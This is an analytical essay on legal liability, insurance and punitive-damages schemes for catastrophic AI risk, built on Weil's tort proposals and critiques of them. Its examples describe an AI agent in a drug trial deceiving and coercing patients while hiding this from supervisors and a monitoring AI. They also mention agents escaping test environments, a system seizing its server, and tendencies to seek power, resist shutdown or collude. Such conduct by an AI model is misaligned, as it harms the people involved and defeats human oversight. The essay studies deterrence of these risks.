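A company is judgment-proof if it cannot pay a damages award in full. The part it cannot pay does not deter it. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed that such a company takes too little care and takes on too many risky projects. If the system in the example would earn $600 million and bring no other benefits, society would be better off without it, with or without the safety measure. The developer would still release it because it expects to keep $400 million.

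Shavell also found that the lack of care is less severe under negligence, which is a point in favour of fault-based liability. Taking proper care frees a developer from all liability under negligence, but only makes a payout less likely under strict liability.

| Developer's worth | What the $300m measure saves it under strict liability | What the measure saves it under negligence | Does it buy the measure? |
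|---|---|---|---|
| $200bn | $100m | $200m | No |
| $400bn | $200m | $400m | Only under negligence |
| $1tn | $500m | $1bn | Yes, under either rule |

The negligence column assumes that the court knows about the measure and would hold a developer that skipped it liable for the whole disaster. Negligence loses this advantage if the measure is too new for a court to expect it. Either way, negligence does little to discourage projects that are not worth their risks.

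Real developers may not be able to pay as much as their size suggests. Much of a technology company's market value reflects the profits investors expect, and those expectations could collapse after a disaster.

Developers in this position have little reason to buy insurance voluntarily. A fair premium for $1 trillion of cover would be $1 billion, and 80% of that premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on other people.

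### Small firms and dangerous work

Companies can also avoid liability by handing dangerous work to smaller companies. In 1973, Allied Chemical subcontracted its production of the pesticide Kepone to Life Sciences Products, a small firm owned and run by two former Allied employees. The firm bought its raw materials from Allied and sold the Kepone back to it. Kepone dust covered the plant's floor, and fumes from the plant sometimes halted traffic nearby. The Environmental Protection Agency fined Life Sciences $3.8 million but never collected it, because the firm was worth $32. *Accidents Waiting to Happen* (Alberini and Austin, 1999) uses this case to introduce a study of whether such cases are common.

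Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, looked for a similar pattern in occupational disease. When workers fall ill decades after exposure to a chemical, the damages can be very large, but the employer may no longer exist. They analysed the entry of small firms into the US economy between 1967 and 1980, when liability rules changed. Small manufacturers entered in especially large numbers where the potential liability for workers' long-term health was high.

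*Organizational Responses To Legal Liability*, by Barney, Edwards and Ringleb, also studied workers' exposure to hazardous materials. It found that companies facing claims over such exposure were more likely to leave stages of production to other firms, and that small firms' production grew. Both studies are consistent with large companies shedding liability, but the evidence is indirect because small firms enter an industry for many reasons.

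Alberini and Austin studied toxic spills. Many US states had passed their own versions of the Superfund law on hazardous waste, some with strict liability and some with negligence. The number of states with strict liability rose from 27 in 1987 to 40 in 1995. For each year in that period, the economists counted the people injured by chemical spills at fixed sites in each state and the District of Columbia.

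The economists Alberini and Austin estimated that strict liability roughly halved injuries, after correcting for the fact that states with a history of serious spills were more likely to adopt it. Without that correction, states with strict liability had more than twice as many injuries as otherwise similar states. Allowing for lasting differences between states, strict liability was still associated with about 40% more injuries. Among the states with strict liability, injuries fell by about 10% for every five years the rule had been in force.

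The correction is questionable because it uses past spills and injuries to predict which states would adopt strict liability, and a state with many spills one year will probably have many the next, whatever its law. The study is better evidence that simple comparisons between states are misleading than that strict liability halves injuries.

The results for small plants are more worrying. In states with strict liability, a 1% rise in the number of manufacturing plants with fewer than 20 workers was associated with a 1.24% rise in injuries, while the number of larger plants made no clear difference. In states with negligence rules, injuries rose with the number of larger plants. *Strict Liability as a Deterrent in Toxic Waste Management* (Alberini and Austin, 1998) had found that small firms caused a disproportionate share of acid, ammonia and chlorine spills under strict liability, though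 the rule made no visible difference for a group of industrial solvents.

Large companies may have handed their riskiest work to small ones, or small firms may have specialized in it on their own. A later version of *Accidents Waiting to Happen* notes that the number of small firms had not necessarily grown in response to strict liability. A company's number of workers is also only a rough guide to what it can pay.

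### From chemical plants to AI companies

An AI developer would find it harder to copy Allied Chemical, because training a frontier model takes enormous computing power that a company worth $32 cannot pay for. A developer could more easily hire a small contractor to run its riskiest agents or hacking tests, but under the ARCH Act the company that trained the model stays liable no matter who runs it.

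The Act also makes it hard to avoid liability by outsourcing the training. Tsalidis covers companies that directed a large enough training run as well as those that carried it out, so a company that orders a model from a contractor and then takes control of it would probably be liable. But passive investors are exempt, so rich backers could still fund an independent start-up and lose no more than they invested.

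The finding about small plants matters mainly because it also applies to large companies. Deterrence weakens when a company is small relative to the harm it might cause. A developer worth $200 billion that might cause a $1 trillion disaster is in the same position as a chemical firm worth $2 million that might cause a $10 million spill.

### Compulsory insurance

Weil's main safeguard against overconfident developers is compulsory insurance, with required coverage that rises with a model's dangerous capabilities. This would also make more money available to victims. Whether it makes developers more careful depends on what insurers can observe.

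Suppose the developer in the example had to insure against the full $1 trillion. If the insurer could verify the $300 million safety measure, it would cut the premium from $1 billion to $500 million, and the developer would buy the measure. If the insurer could not tell whether the developer had taken precautions, the premium would stay at $1 billion, and the developer would have no financial reason to take any, because the insurer would pay for all the harm. The developer would even skip a $50 million measure that halved the risk, though it would have bought that measure without insurance. Shavell concluded that compulsory insurance could make accidents more likely, although it would still discourage projects that are not worth their risks.

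Partial insurance reduces a developer's caution less than full insurance does. If the policy paid only $100 billion, the developer would still lose everything in a $1 trillion disaster, so it would have almost as much reason to prevent one as it would without insurance. It would become careless mainly about accidents small enough for the policy to cover.

Partial insurance cover also does less good. The $300 million measure would pay for itself only if the developer's own money and its insurance added up to at least $600 billion, which would require $400 billion of cover. By comparison, private insurers provide about $500 million of liability cover for a US nuclear plant.

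A legislature could instead require developers to hold a minimum amount of their own money. Shavell (*Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, 2005) found that this can work better than insurance if insurers cannot observe how careful a company is, because the company still has its own money at stake. But the requirement also keeps out companies that cannot meet it, even if their projects are worthwhile. A $600 billion minimum would leave frontier AI to a few of the world's richest companies.

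Insurers might also refuse to sell the required cover. *Environmental Risk Management Through Insurance* describes how insurers left the pollution market after Congress passed the Superfund law in 1980. By 1983, at least a dozen insurers were selling pollution cover, and more than 40 had formed a pool to spread the risk. By the end of 1984, London's reinsurers (companies that insure other insurers) had withdrawn, and only about eight pollution insurers were left worldwide, just two of which covered heavy risks such as chemical plants. If the law required insurance before a model could be released, a similar withdrawal would prevent developers from releasing models unless they could put up enough money another way.

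Similar rules have worked reasonably well for environmental damage. Boyd (2002), in *Financial responsibility for environmental obligations*, concluded that US rules requiring companies to show they can pay for such damage had significantly improved deterrence and cost recovery.

The ARCH Act does not require developers to carry insurance or hold a minimum amount of money. Insurers could probably pay for harms near the bottom of the Act's range, such as $1 billion for 100 deaths, though the Future of Life Institute may be right, in its introduction to the bill, that no insurer could absorb the worst failures. Without an insurance requirement, the families of those killed could win their case against a young company and still collect very little.

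### What insurers cover now

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) distinguishes insurance policies that cover AI explicitly, policies that exclude it, and policies that do not mention it. Insurers call the last kind silent cover. If a company's AI agent damages a customer's data and the company's policy was written with human mistakes in mind, the company and its insurer may dispute whether the policy applies.

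Insurers have begun to address AI explicitly in their policies, some by covering it and others by excluding it. In 2025 the start-up Armilla began selling policies through Lloyd's of London that cover claims over AI tools that perform worse than expected. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. A business may therefore be able to insure a customer-service chatbot while its general policy no longer covers harm caused by its other AI tools.

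An AI catastrophe is much harder to insure than the harm a faulty chatbot causes. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* adapts a classic list of conditions for an insurable risk. Losses should be random and limited in size. The insurer should be able to estimate them and should not know far less about the risk than its customer. The premium should be acceptable to both sides. An AI catastrophe does not meet most of these conditions. There are no past cases from which to estimate the risk, the developer knows far more than the insurer, and the loss has no obvious limit. Thousands of companies may also run the same model, so one flaw could produce thousands of claims in the same week.

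### The nuclear model

Nuclear power once posed a similar problem for insurers. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 made the industry insurable by channelling claims to the plant's operator, requiring insurance and capping total liability. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes three layers of compensation for victims. Private insurers pay roughly the first $500 million, and the nuclear industry collectively pays about the next $13 billion, whichever plant had the accident. The government is responsible for the third layer, but for a commercial plant Congress would have to decide how much to pay.

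*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes adapting this system for AI. Developers of frontier models would be strictly and exclusively liable for events that cause, or easily could have caused, catastrophic losses. The law would cap their liability and require them to insure against it.

Trout expects the insurers to act partly as regulators. They would probably have to pool their money to offer such large policies, as nuclear insurers do, and a pool would not lose customers to a less demanding rival. The nuclear pool's specialized engineers regularly inspect plants. The plants' operators also belong to an institute that does its own inspections. When one utility ignored its warnings, the institute showed them to the company's board and the federal regulator, which led to the chief executive's dismissal. AI insurers would need similar access to training records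 and internal tests, and the law could give them that access.

The cap is the most controversial part. Trout argues that bankruptcy already limits what any company can pay, so a cap well above a developer's own wealth, backed by insurance, is an improvement. That is clearly true of small developers. A start-up worth $1 billion would expect to pay only $1 million for the 0.1% risk in the example. If it had to carry $200 billion of insurance, the fair premium for the same risk would be $200 million.

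The same cap would change almost nothing for a developer already worth $200 billion, which would still not pay for the $300 million measure. Trout doubts that a cap much above $200 billion would make developers more careful, and thinks it would mainly make them do less. But a higher cap would make them take more care wherever measures like the one in the example exist, and doing less may be the right response to a system whose expected harm exceeds its benefits.

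The nuclear sums would be far too small. The first two layers come to about $13.5 billion, or 1.35% of a $1 trillion loss, and the developer in the example could by itself pay much more than that. The pool is the more useful idea to copy, because it raises money from companies that had no part in the accident.

### Making rivals pay

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes such a pool without a cap. If a frontier developer caused a catastrophe and could not pay for all the damage, the other frontier developers would have to cover the rest. A formula would set each company's share according to its risk, using measures such as computing power, model size and revenue from AI. Friedman bases the proposal on state funds that make healthy insurers pay the claims of failed ones.

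Suppose the $200 billion developer has four rivals that could each pay $150 billion. Victims of the $1 trillion disaster would collect $800 billion instead of $200 billion. The rivals would together expect to lose $600 million because of a system they did not build, and the $300 million safety measure would halve that loss. They could offer $250 million towards the measure and leave the developer to pay the other $50 million. Both sides would gain, since the measure would reduce the developer's expected loss by $100 million and the rivals' by $300 million.

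The rivals could make such a deal only if they knew about the measure and could check that the developer had taken it. Each would also prefer the other three to pay. Friedman suggests that the companies could agree on shared safety practices and outside audits, or set up a joint insurer that offers more cover to safer members. Because agreements between competitors can break antitrust law, the statute could include an exemption. Legislators would have to draft it carefully, since the companies could use safety standards to keep newcomers out.

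Under Friedman's formula, a developer could lower its share by using less computing power or earning less from AI, but not by taking precautions that the formula doesn't include. A careful company could also go bankrupt because of a reckless competitor that it had no power to stop.

Companies might take more risks if they knew that rivals would cover the cost. Friedman's simplest solution is to make rivals pay only after the responsible developer has run out of money, so that it has as much to lose as it does today. But this could destroy a company close to an important safety breakthrough, or let a less scrupulous company buy its technology, so Friedman also considers making rivals pay everything above a fixed amount. If that amount were $50 billion, the $300 million measure would save the developer only $25 million instead of $100 million. Friedman suggests offsetting this by making the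 developer repay its rivals over time.

Even the whole industry could not pay for the worst disasters. Friedman cites estimates that Hurricane Katrina caused $125 billion in damage and that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion. The five companies in the example could pay for six disasters the size of Katrina, but only 5% of the cost of the pandemic. They might be able to pay even less, because a disaster that ruined one AI company would probably reduce the value of the others.

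### The state as insurer of last resort

A government can raise more money than any industry, and it would probably help the victims of a catastrophe even if it had not promised to. Trout (2024) argues in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* that the government should therefore charge developers for the risk in advance. Developers above a computing threshold would have to join a public scheme and pay a fee for each training run.

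The fee has a large advantage over damages because the developer only has to afford the expected harm. The developer in the example can't pay $1 trillion in damages, but it can pay a $1 billion fee, and it would buy the safety measure if that cut the fee to $500 million. The fee would work even if the disaster left no court to award damages and no government to pay them. Trout also considers such a fee a clearer signal than the punitive damages that Weil proposes.

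To estimate the risk, Trout would survey independent experts and developers, and pay them using the Bayesian Truth Serum. Respondents earn more for an answer that turns out to be more common than the panel predicted. If the panel expected 10% of its members to put a risk at 1 in 1,000 and 25% did, the people who gave that answer would be paid well. In theory, people do best by answering honestly as long as they expect most others to do the same. Developers would have a reason to understate the risk, so Trout would keep them in the minority and could ignore a company's own answers when setting its fee.

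Even honest experts can misjudge the chance of the disaster. If they put it at 0.01% instead of 0.1%, the fee would be $100 million, and the developer would not spend $300 million to halve the risk. If they put it at 1%, the fee would be $10 billion, and the developer might abandon a system worth several billion dollars to society. Trout's fee is in effect a tax, and Weil prefers liability to a tax on AI partly because such errors are possible.

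Trout criticizes the fees the government charged nuclear operators for its protection, because they depended only on a plant's maximum power output and so gave operators no reason to run the plant more safely. His own fee might have the same problem, because he recommends basing it on computing power, adjusted for how efficiently the developer uses it. Unless the survey also asked about each company's precautions, the developer in the example would pay the same fee whether or not it took the $300 million measure.

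Part of the money would go towards safety research, which benefits every developer but which each would rather let the others pay for. Developers would choose projects to support, and the government would add more money to those with many supporters. Under the usual formula for this method, a project that received $1 million from each of ten developers would end up with $100 million, while one that received $10 million from a single developer would get nothing extra. Developers could abuse this by secretly funding each other's projects, so Trout would add safeguards against collusion.

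*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) objects that state-backed compensation may let companies keep the profits from AI while the public bears the losses. Governments might also compete to attract developers by offering them generous protection. Charging developers a proper fee for that protection would answer the first objection, but they would lobby to keep it low. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* is more favourable, noting that the nuclear scheme has earned the US government a modest profit. That is encouraging, but a scheme for rare disasters will usually look profitable until one happens. The same paper suggests that a government could demand better security and more transparency in return for its backing.

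### Court orders

Aguirre would also let courts issue injunctions ordering a developer to stop dangerous work before it causes harm. An injunction does not depend on what the developer can pay. US courts generally grant one only if money would not make up for the harm, which is easy to show when the harm is a pandemic.

It is much harder to show that the harm is likely. In Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council (2008), the Supreme Court held that a claimant seeking an injunction before trial must prove that irreparable harm is likely, not just possible. A 0.1% chance of a $1 trillion disaster would probably fail that test, even though its expected cost is $1 billion. A legislature could set a lower standard for AI, but judges would then have to decide how dangerous a system is before anything has gone wrong.

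Injunctions therefore look most useful after a warning. If a developer's agents have escaped from a test environment, a court could order the developer to stop such tests until it fixes the flaw, without estimating the chance of a catastrophe. The nonprofit that sued OpenAI in September is asking for restrictions after an incident of this kind.

Under the ARCH Act, a state attorney general could seek an injunction and civil penalties of up to $5 million per violation, or more if the catastrophe disrupted critical infrastructure. But the Act does not list anything a developer must do or avoid before a catastrophe, so a court might decide there is no violation to stop until the catastrophe has happened. If legislators want the attorney general to be able to act earlier, they should state that in the bill and specify how much danger would justify it.

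## Punitive damages for uninsurable catastrophic risk

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil (2024) proposes using punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation to punish or deter, to make developers pay for creating catastrophic risk. If an AI system causes harm that its developer can afford to pay for, and the accident suggests that the system could have caused a catastrophe too large for anyone to pay for, the developer would compensate the victims and also pay for the risk it imposed on everyone else. A court order can stop a developer from repeating a dangerous test, but it doesn't make the developer pay for the danger it has already created.

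### A drug trial that goes wrong

Weil's main example is an AI agent that runs a clinical trial of a risky new drug. The agent cannot recruit enough patients honestly. Instead of telling its human supervisors, it deceives some people and pressures others into taking part, and it hides this from the supervisors and a second AI system that monitors it. The drug makes the patients seriously ill, and they sue.

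The people who deployed the agent presumably thought it was safe, but they could not have been confident that any failure would be this limited. An agent equally willing to deceive but more patient might have behaved well until it had a chance to do something far worse.

Weil gives figures for the example in his Lawfare article. If 100 patients each suffer $100,000 in harm, ordinary damages come to $10 million. A jury also finds that deploying the agent carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, so the expected cost of that risk was $2 billion. Divided among the patients, that would give each $20 million in punitive damages as well as the $100,000.

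In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan describes a developer choosing between two ways of releasing a model. One has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, and the other is more profitable but has a 1% chance of causing $5 trillion. If the developer is worth less than $1 trillion, either disaster would bankrupt it, so strict liability gives it no reason to choose the safer release. Ramakrishnan uses the example to defend negligence, but it also illustrates the gap that Weil wants to fill. Under Weil's proposal, the expected cost of the risk would be $10 billion for the safer release and $50 billion for the other, and the developer could expect to pay more after a small accident if it had chosen the more dangerous one.

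Weil would also count some failed attempts to seize power, such as when a system scams people online to build up resources and takes over the server it runs on before its developer shuts it down. The breach of Hugging Face might also qualify if the company sued.

### The usual case for punitive damages

Economists have long justified punitive damages differently, by pointing out that some wrongdoers escape lawsuits. Suppose a company does $100,000 of harm to each of many people, but only one victim in four sues. If each victim who sues receives $100,000, the company pays for only a quarter of the harm, so each must receive $400,000 for the company to pay for all of it. A. Mitchell Polinsky, a law professor, and Shavell made the best-known case for this approach, which Weil discusses in the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*.

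The usual method, from Polinsky and Shavell, divides the harm by the chance of a successful lawsuit, so that damages also account for victims who do not sue. It fails for human extinction, after which that chance is zero. Weil wants developers to pay for the risk of such harm before it happens, so he would add punitive damages in cases about smaller accidents, whose victims can still sue.

### The formula

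Weil gives a formula for each claimant's punitive damages in his post *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*:

S = N × (CP/CT) × (EP/EA)

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| S | Punitive damages for this claimant | To be calculated |
| N | Expected harm from the developer's conduct for which victims could not collect | $80bn |
| CP | The claimant's compensatory damages | $2m |
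| CT | Total expected harm for which victims could collect | $400m |
| EP | How closely the catastrophic risk moves with the claimant's kind of injury | 0.9 |
| EA | The average of that figure across all the harms in CT | 0.6 |

The value of N in the table comes from a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction. US regulators value a life at about $10 million when they weigh the costs and benefits of a rule. At that price, the deaths of 8 billion people would cost $80 quadrillion, and a millionth of that is $80 billion. The figure leaves out future generations.

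EP is an elasticity, the percentage reduction in the risk of catastrophe divided by the percentage reduction in the patients' expected harm. If precautions that halve the expected harm also halve the risk of catastrophe, EP is 1. If the same precautions cut that risk by only 10%, EP is 0.2. The higher EP is, the more a developer trying to prevent this kind of injury would also reduce the risk of catastrophe.

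The claimant in the example suffered 0.5% of the total harm, and the injury is 1.5 times as closely connected to the catastrophic risk as the average injury. The award is therefore $80 billion × 0.005 × 1.5, or $600 million, which is 300 times the claimant's compensation.

The punitive awards to all claimants should add up to N. Suppose the agent's deception causes half of the $400 million in harm, with an elasticity of 0.9, and ordinary dosing errors cause the other half, with an elasticity of 0.3. The average elasticity is then 0.6.

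| Cause of injury | Compensation | Elasticity ÷ average | Punitive damages | Multiple of compensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | $200m | 1.5 | $60bn | 300 |
| Dosing errors | $200m | 0.5 | $20bn | 100 |
| Total | $400m | | $80bn | 200 |

This works for any mixture of injuries, as long as EA is an average weighted by damages. The awards add up to N/EA times the sum of every claimant's (CP/CT) × EP. That sum is the weighted average elasticity, EA, so the total is N.

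A simple average would not work. If deception caused only $100 million of the harm and dosing errors $300 million, the average elasticity weighted by harm would be 0.45. A court that used the simple average, 0.6, would award only $60 billion in total. Weil's post describes EA as an average without specifying the weights, so a statute should specify them.

Developers get little credit under the formula for preventing only the small accidents. If a developer halved the harm to patients without making a catastrophe less likely, CT would fall to $200 million but N would stay at $80 billion. Fewer patients would share the same total, so each would receive twice as much. To pay less, the developer would have to reduce N or prevent the small accidents altogether.

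In almost every US state, the family of someone killed in an accident can claim for its own losses and for what the victim suffered before death, but not for the value of the victim's life to the victim. Weil notes that a quick, painless extinction would leave no grieving relatives, so under a strict application of this rule the damages, and therefore N, would be zero. He doubts that a court persuaded by the rest of his argument would reach such an absurd result, but he still recommends that legislatures change the rule.

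### Estimating the risk

Juries already estimate compensation, but N is much harder to estimate. Weil suggests that experts use model evaluations, which test what an AI system can do and what it tends to do. The experts would identify particular ways the system could cause a catastrophe and run two sets of tests for each. One set would estimate the chance that the system is capable of causing the catastrophe in that way, and the other the chance that it would do so if it could.

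Suppose tests suggest a 2% chance that an agent could disable a national power grid, and a 1-in-1,000 chance that it would do so if able. The chance of a blackout is then 1 in 50,000. If the blackout would cost $1 trillion, this risk adds $20 million to N. Suppose there is also a 10% chance that the model could give decisive help to somebody planning a pandemic, and a 1-in-20,000 chance that somebody would use it that way if the model were capable of it. That is a 1-in-200,000 chance of a $20 trillion disaster, which adds another $100 million to N.

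The total of $120 million is a minimum, because the experts will not have thought of everything. Weil would therefore also have them consider general warning signs, such as a tendency to seek power, deceive people, resist being shut down or collude with other AI systems. He names METR and Apollo Research, which test AI models, as examples of evaluators that could do this work.

The court also has to decide which risks to include in N. It should leave out any harm that the developer or its insurers could pay for, since victims could collect ordinary damages for it. Weil's paper put the most insurers could cover at $1 trillion, but he told AXRP that policies tend to stop at around $10 billion. He would start with a low limit and raise it for any developer that could show it had more coverage.

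Weil would have the court estimate N as of when the developer trained or deployed the system, whichever decision led to the harm. The jury would ask how a reasonable person would have estimated the risk, given what the developer knew or should have known. Evidence that emerges after the accident could distort the figure in either direction. If experts learned of the deception and concluded that such an agent had a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing extinction, N would rise a hundredfold to $8 trillion. But if the company had since withdrawn the agent, the remaining risk might be close to zero. Neither number fairly measures the developer's decision, and the developer can respond only to risks it could have known about.

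The accident would still be useful evidence, because it could help experts choose which dangers to analyse and might reveal that the developer had overlooked something obvious. But jurors would have to use the accident to work out what the developer should have known without treating it as proof that the risk was high all along, which is difficult.

The words "should have known" also bring back some of the disputes that strict liability is meant to avoid. The patients could get compensation without proving carelessness, but to establish N they might have to prove which tests a reasonable developer would have run and what those tests would have found.

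### Three hundred times the harm

Existing US law would probably not allow the $600 million award. States generally permit punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, so a careful company does not pay them. Ramakrishnan quotes the *Restatement of Torts*, an influential summary of US tort law, which requires an evil motive or "reckless indifference to the rights of others".

Some developers might meet that standard. Ramakrishnan thinks a company that defended releasing a dangerous model by saying it had no way to reduce the danger would invite punitive damages. But the jury would then be punishing the company for its recklessness, and nothing in current law directs the jury to award N.

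The US Constitution also limits punitive damages. The Congressional Research Service (2007) explains that states have broad discretion over these awards, but that due process forbids "grossly excessive" ones. In BMW v. Gore, the U.S. Supreme Court (1996) established how courts should apply this limit. BMW had sold Ira Gore a new car without telling him that it had been partly repainted, and the Alabama courts awarded him $2 million in punitive damages, 500 times his loss. The Supreme Court held that this ratio was clearly unacceptable, though it declined to set an exact maximum. Courts must consider how reprehensible the conduct was, how the award compares with the actual and potential harm to the claimant, and what penalties the law provides for similar misconduct.

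State Farm v. Campbell (2003) tightened the limit. The Court rejected $145 million in punitive damages on top of $1 million in compensation, and said ratios below ten to one are more likely to be constitutional. At nine to one, the patient with $2 million in compensation would receive $18 million in punitive damages instead of $600 million. All the patients together would receive $3.6 billion, or 4.5% of N.

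The most serious obstacle is Philip Morris v. Williams. An Oregon jury found that Philip Morris had deceived Jesse Williams, a smoker who died of lung cancer, about the dangers of smoking. It awarded his widow $821,000 in compensation and $79.5 million in punitive damages. Her lawyer had told the jurors to think about how many other people like Williams there had been in Oregon. The opinion, reproduced in Justia's *Philip Morris USA v. Williams* (2007), holds by five votes to four that a jury may not punish a company for harming people outside the case. The company has no chance to show, for example, that another smoker knew the risks, and the jury has to guess how many other victims there were and how badly they suffered.

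A jury may treat danger to the public as a sign that the company behaved especially badly. It may also consider harm that could have happened, but only to the claimant. In the extinction example, the patient's own share of N is a millionth of $10 million, or $10. The rest, about $80 billion, represents danger to people outside the case.

A claimant could try to distinguish Philip Morris on the ground that the potential victims have not yet been harmed. The company would be paying for a risk it took, and it would not have to pay twice, because nobody could sue after an extinction. But the justices were also worried about speculation, and estimating the chance of human extinction is far more speculative than counting Oregon's smokers.

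Courts sometimes allow very high ratios. In TXO v. Alliance Resources (1993), the Supreme Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages on an actual loss of $19,000, partly because the company's scheme could have cost the claimant millions. The case helps Weil less than it seems to, because the potential loss was the claimant's own. Williams's widow also kept her award, after the Oregon Supreme Court upheld it again for a different reason and the US Supreme Court let that decision stand.

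### What legislation could change

Weil accepts that these barriers are formidable. He argues that state courts could drop the requirement of malice or recklessness, because the main purpose of punitive damages is to deter conduct that compensation alone does not deter enough. A company can underestimate a catastrophe without being malicious. But Polinsky and Shavell made much the same argument decades ago without persuading the courts, and Weil does not expect to persuade them either. A court would also find it hard to change the rule for AI alone.

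Weil therefore relies mainly on legislation. A state could pass a statute that abolishes the malice requirement for AI and announces the formula in advance. He thinks such a statute might also satisfy the Constitution, because one of the Supreme Court's concerns is that companies have fair notice of the penalties they face.

Advance notice would help, but it would not solve the problem in Philip Morris. Even if a statute specified exactly how a jury would calculate N, the jury would still be making developers pay for danger to people outside the case, and a state cannot override the Supreme Court's reading of the Constitution.

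A civil penalty equal to N, paid by the developer to the state, might avoid this problem. A state attorney general represents the whole public, so the objection about strangers to the case would be weaker. But the penalty would be subject to the constitutional ban on excessive fines, and a developer would argue that $80 billion is excessive for an accident that caused $400 million in harm. The state could reply that the sum matches the risk, and it is hard to predict who would win.

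The politics are difficult too. Weil observes that tort reform by legislatures almost always makes it harder to sue, and that many state legislators he has spoken to are afraid to oppose the technology industry. He hopes this could change if a crisis led politicians to consider banning the training of advanced models, because making developers pay for risk would then look moderate by comparison.

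### Whether the numbers are guesswork

Trout made four criticisms of Weil's proposal and offered a government fee as an alternative. The proposal is legally unprecedented and would disrupt the rest of tort law. Small accidents related to the catastrophic risk may be hard to find. Courts would estimate the risk inconsistently and without using all the available information. The signal to developers would be so indirect and unreliable that they might prefer to invest in lawyers rather than safety.

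Trout is right that the estimates would vary widely. If a developer's expert put the chance of extinction at one in a billion, N would be $80 million. If the patients' expert put it at one in 10,000, N would be $8 trillion. Jurors would have to choose a number between the two, which differ by a factor of 100,000.

Weil replies that every policy for reducing AI risk depends on an estimate of how large the risk is, even if nobody states it. A regulator that requires a $300 million safety measure is assuming the measure prevents at least that much harm. This is a fair point, but the regulator only has to decide whether the benefit exceeds $300 million, while the jury needs a figure for N.

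He also argues that juries need only be right on average, because developers respond to what they expect to pay. That is true only if the developer could afford the highest awards. Otherwise, inconsistent awards favour the developer even if juries have no bias. Suppose the correct figure is $80 billion, but half of all juries would award $8 billion and half $152 billion. The average award is correct, but a developer worth $100 billion can pay no more than that, so it expects to pay only $54 billion.

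A legislature could reduce the inconsistency with a simpler formula. The economist Robin Hanson suggested a checklist of ways AI might kill everyone, with punitive damages rising by a fixed formula for each item that applied to the accident. Weil objects that many of the items are matters of degree and that the formula is arbitrary. For instance, if an AI system made small changes to its own code, the parties could argue about whether it had improved itself. But Weil would welcome a fixed formula if researchers could find one that tracked the risk well, and a legislature could then require juries to use it.

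Trout's remark about lawyers applies to most expensive litigation, but the effect could be larger here because N is so uncertain. The developer worth $200 billion, whose system has a 0.1% chance of causing $1 trillion in harm, could pay for the first $200 billion, so N is 0.1% of the remaining $800 billion, or $800 million. A $300 million safety measure would halve the risk. If a smaller accident and a lawsuit were certain, the measure would save the developer $400 million in punitive damages and $100 million in the compensation it expects to pay after a catastrophe, so it would be a good investment.

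But suppose the developer could spend $100 million on lawyers and experts who would persuade juries to accept half the true value of N. That would also save $400 million in punitive damages. Once the developer had hired them, the safety measure would save only $200 million in punitive damages and $100 million in compensation, just enough to cover the measure's cost. Trout's fee avoids this problem because an agency sets it instead of a jury, though developers would have a reason to lobby that agency.

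### Preventing the accident but not the catastrophe

The examples so far have assumed that a small accident happens and leads to a lawsuit. A developer that thinks this is unlikely expects to pay much less in damages. Weil's calculation for the drug trial divides N among the patients who were actually injured, so the developer pays N in total, and only if there is an accident.

| Chance of an accident and lawsuit | Expected punitive damages without the measure | Total saving from the $300m measure | Does the developer buy it? |
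|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $800m | $500m | Yes |
| 50% | $400m | $300m | Breaks even |
| 5% | $40m | $120m | No |

Punitive damages could encourage developers to hide the risk of catastrophe rather than reduce it. Suppose the chance of an accident and lawsuit is 50%. A $50 million filter would cut it to 5% by stopping the agent from lying to patients, but the agent would be just as willing to deceive people when the stakes are higher. The filter would save the developer $360 million in expected punitive damages and leave the risk of catastrophe unchanged. The developer would then have no financial reason to buy the $300 million measure that does reduce the risk. Weil acknowledges that companies might eliminate the small accidents without solving the larger problem.

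The elasticities in his formula are supposed to prevent this by directing the largest awards to accidents that developers can best avoid by making the system safer overall. But the elasticity depends on which precaution the court considers. Training the agent to be honest might halve the patients' expected harm and cut the catastrophic risk by 45%, an elasticity of 0.9. The filter might also halve the expected harm but cut the catastrophic risk by only 1%, an elasticity of 0.02. If the filter is cheaper, the developer will use it whatever elasticity the court would have chosen. Because each elasticity matters only relative to the average, the total stays at N even if every elasticity is tiny.

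A better solution is Polinsky and Shavell's method, which makes the award larger when accidents are rarer. If the chance of an accident and lawsuit were 5%, the court would multiply N by 20 and award $16 billion. The developer would then expect to pay $800 million with or without the filter, so the filter would be a waste of money and the $300 million measure would again be worth buying.

Weil's formula for punitive damages divides by CT, which he defines as the total harm the developer could have expected to pay for. That figure would account for the chance that no accident happened. If an accident has a 5% chance of happening and would cause $400 million in harm, the expected harm is $20 million, and dividing by $20 million instead of $400 million makes the awards 20 times larger. But elsewhere in the same post, Weil treats CT as the harm the system has actually done. Legislators would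 have to choose between the two in writing a statute. Using the expected harm gives developers much better incentives, but it requires the jury to estimate another probability.

Even the larger awards stop working when an accident is unlikely enough. If the chance of an accident were 0.4%, the award would be $200 billion, which is everything the developer has. If a better filter cut the chance to 0.1%, the award would have to be $800 billion. The developer could still pay only $200 billion, so it would expect to pay $200 million instead of $800 million.

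### Catastrophes without a warning

Weil expresses the same limit as a ratio. If 1,000 small accidents happen for every catastrophe, punitive damages can deal with catastrophes up to 1,000 times as large as the biggest award that victims could collect. For a developer that could pay $200 billion, the limit would be $200 trillion at that ratio, and $2 trillion if only ten small accidents happened for every catastrophe. Punitive damages could deal with extinction, valued at $80 quadrillion, only if there were at least 400,000 small accidents for each catastrophe. If the chance of extinction were one in a million, the chance of a small accident would have to be at least 40%.

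Weil's proposal can work without any warning accidents if fear of punitive damages leads developers to address the danger first. But developers must believe that such an accident is reasonably likely if they leave the danger in place. In *The limits of liability*, Weil (2024) accepts that punitive damages would not reduce risks that are unlikely to produce warning accidents.

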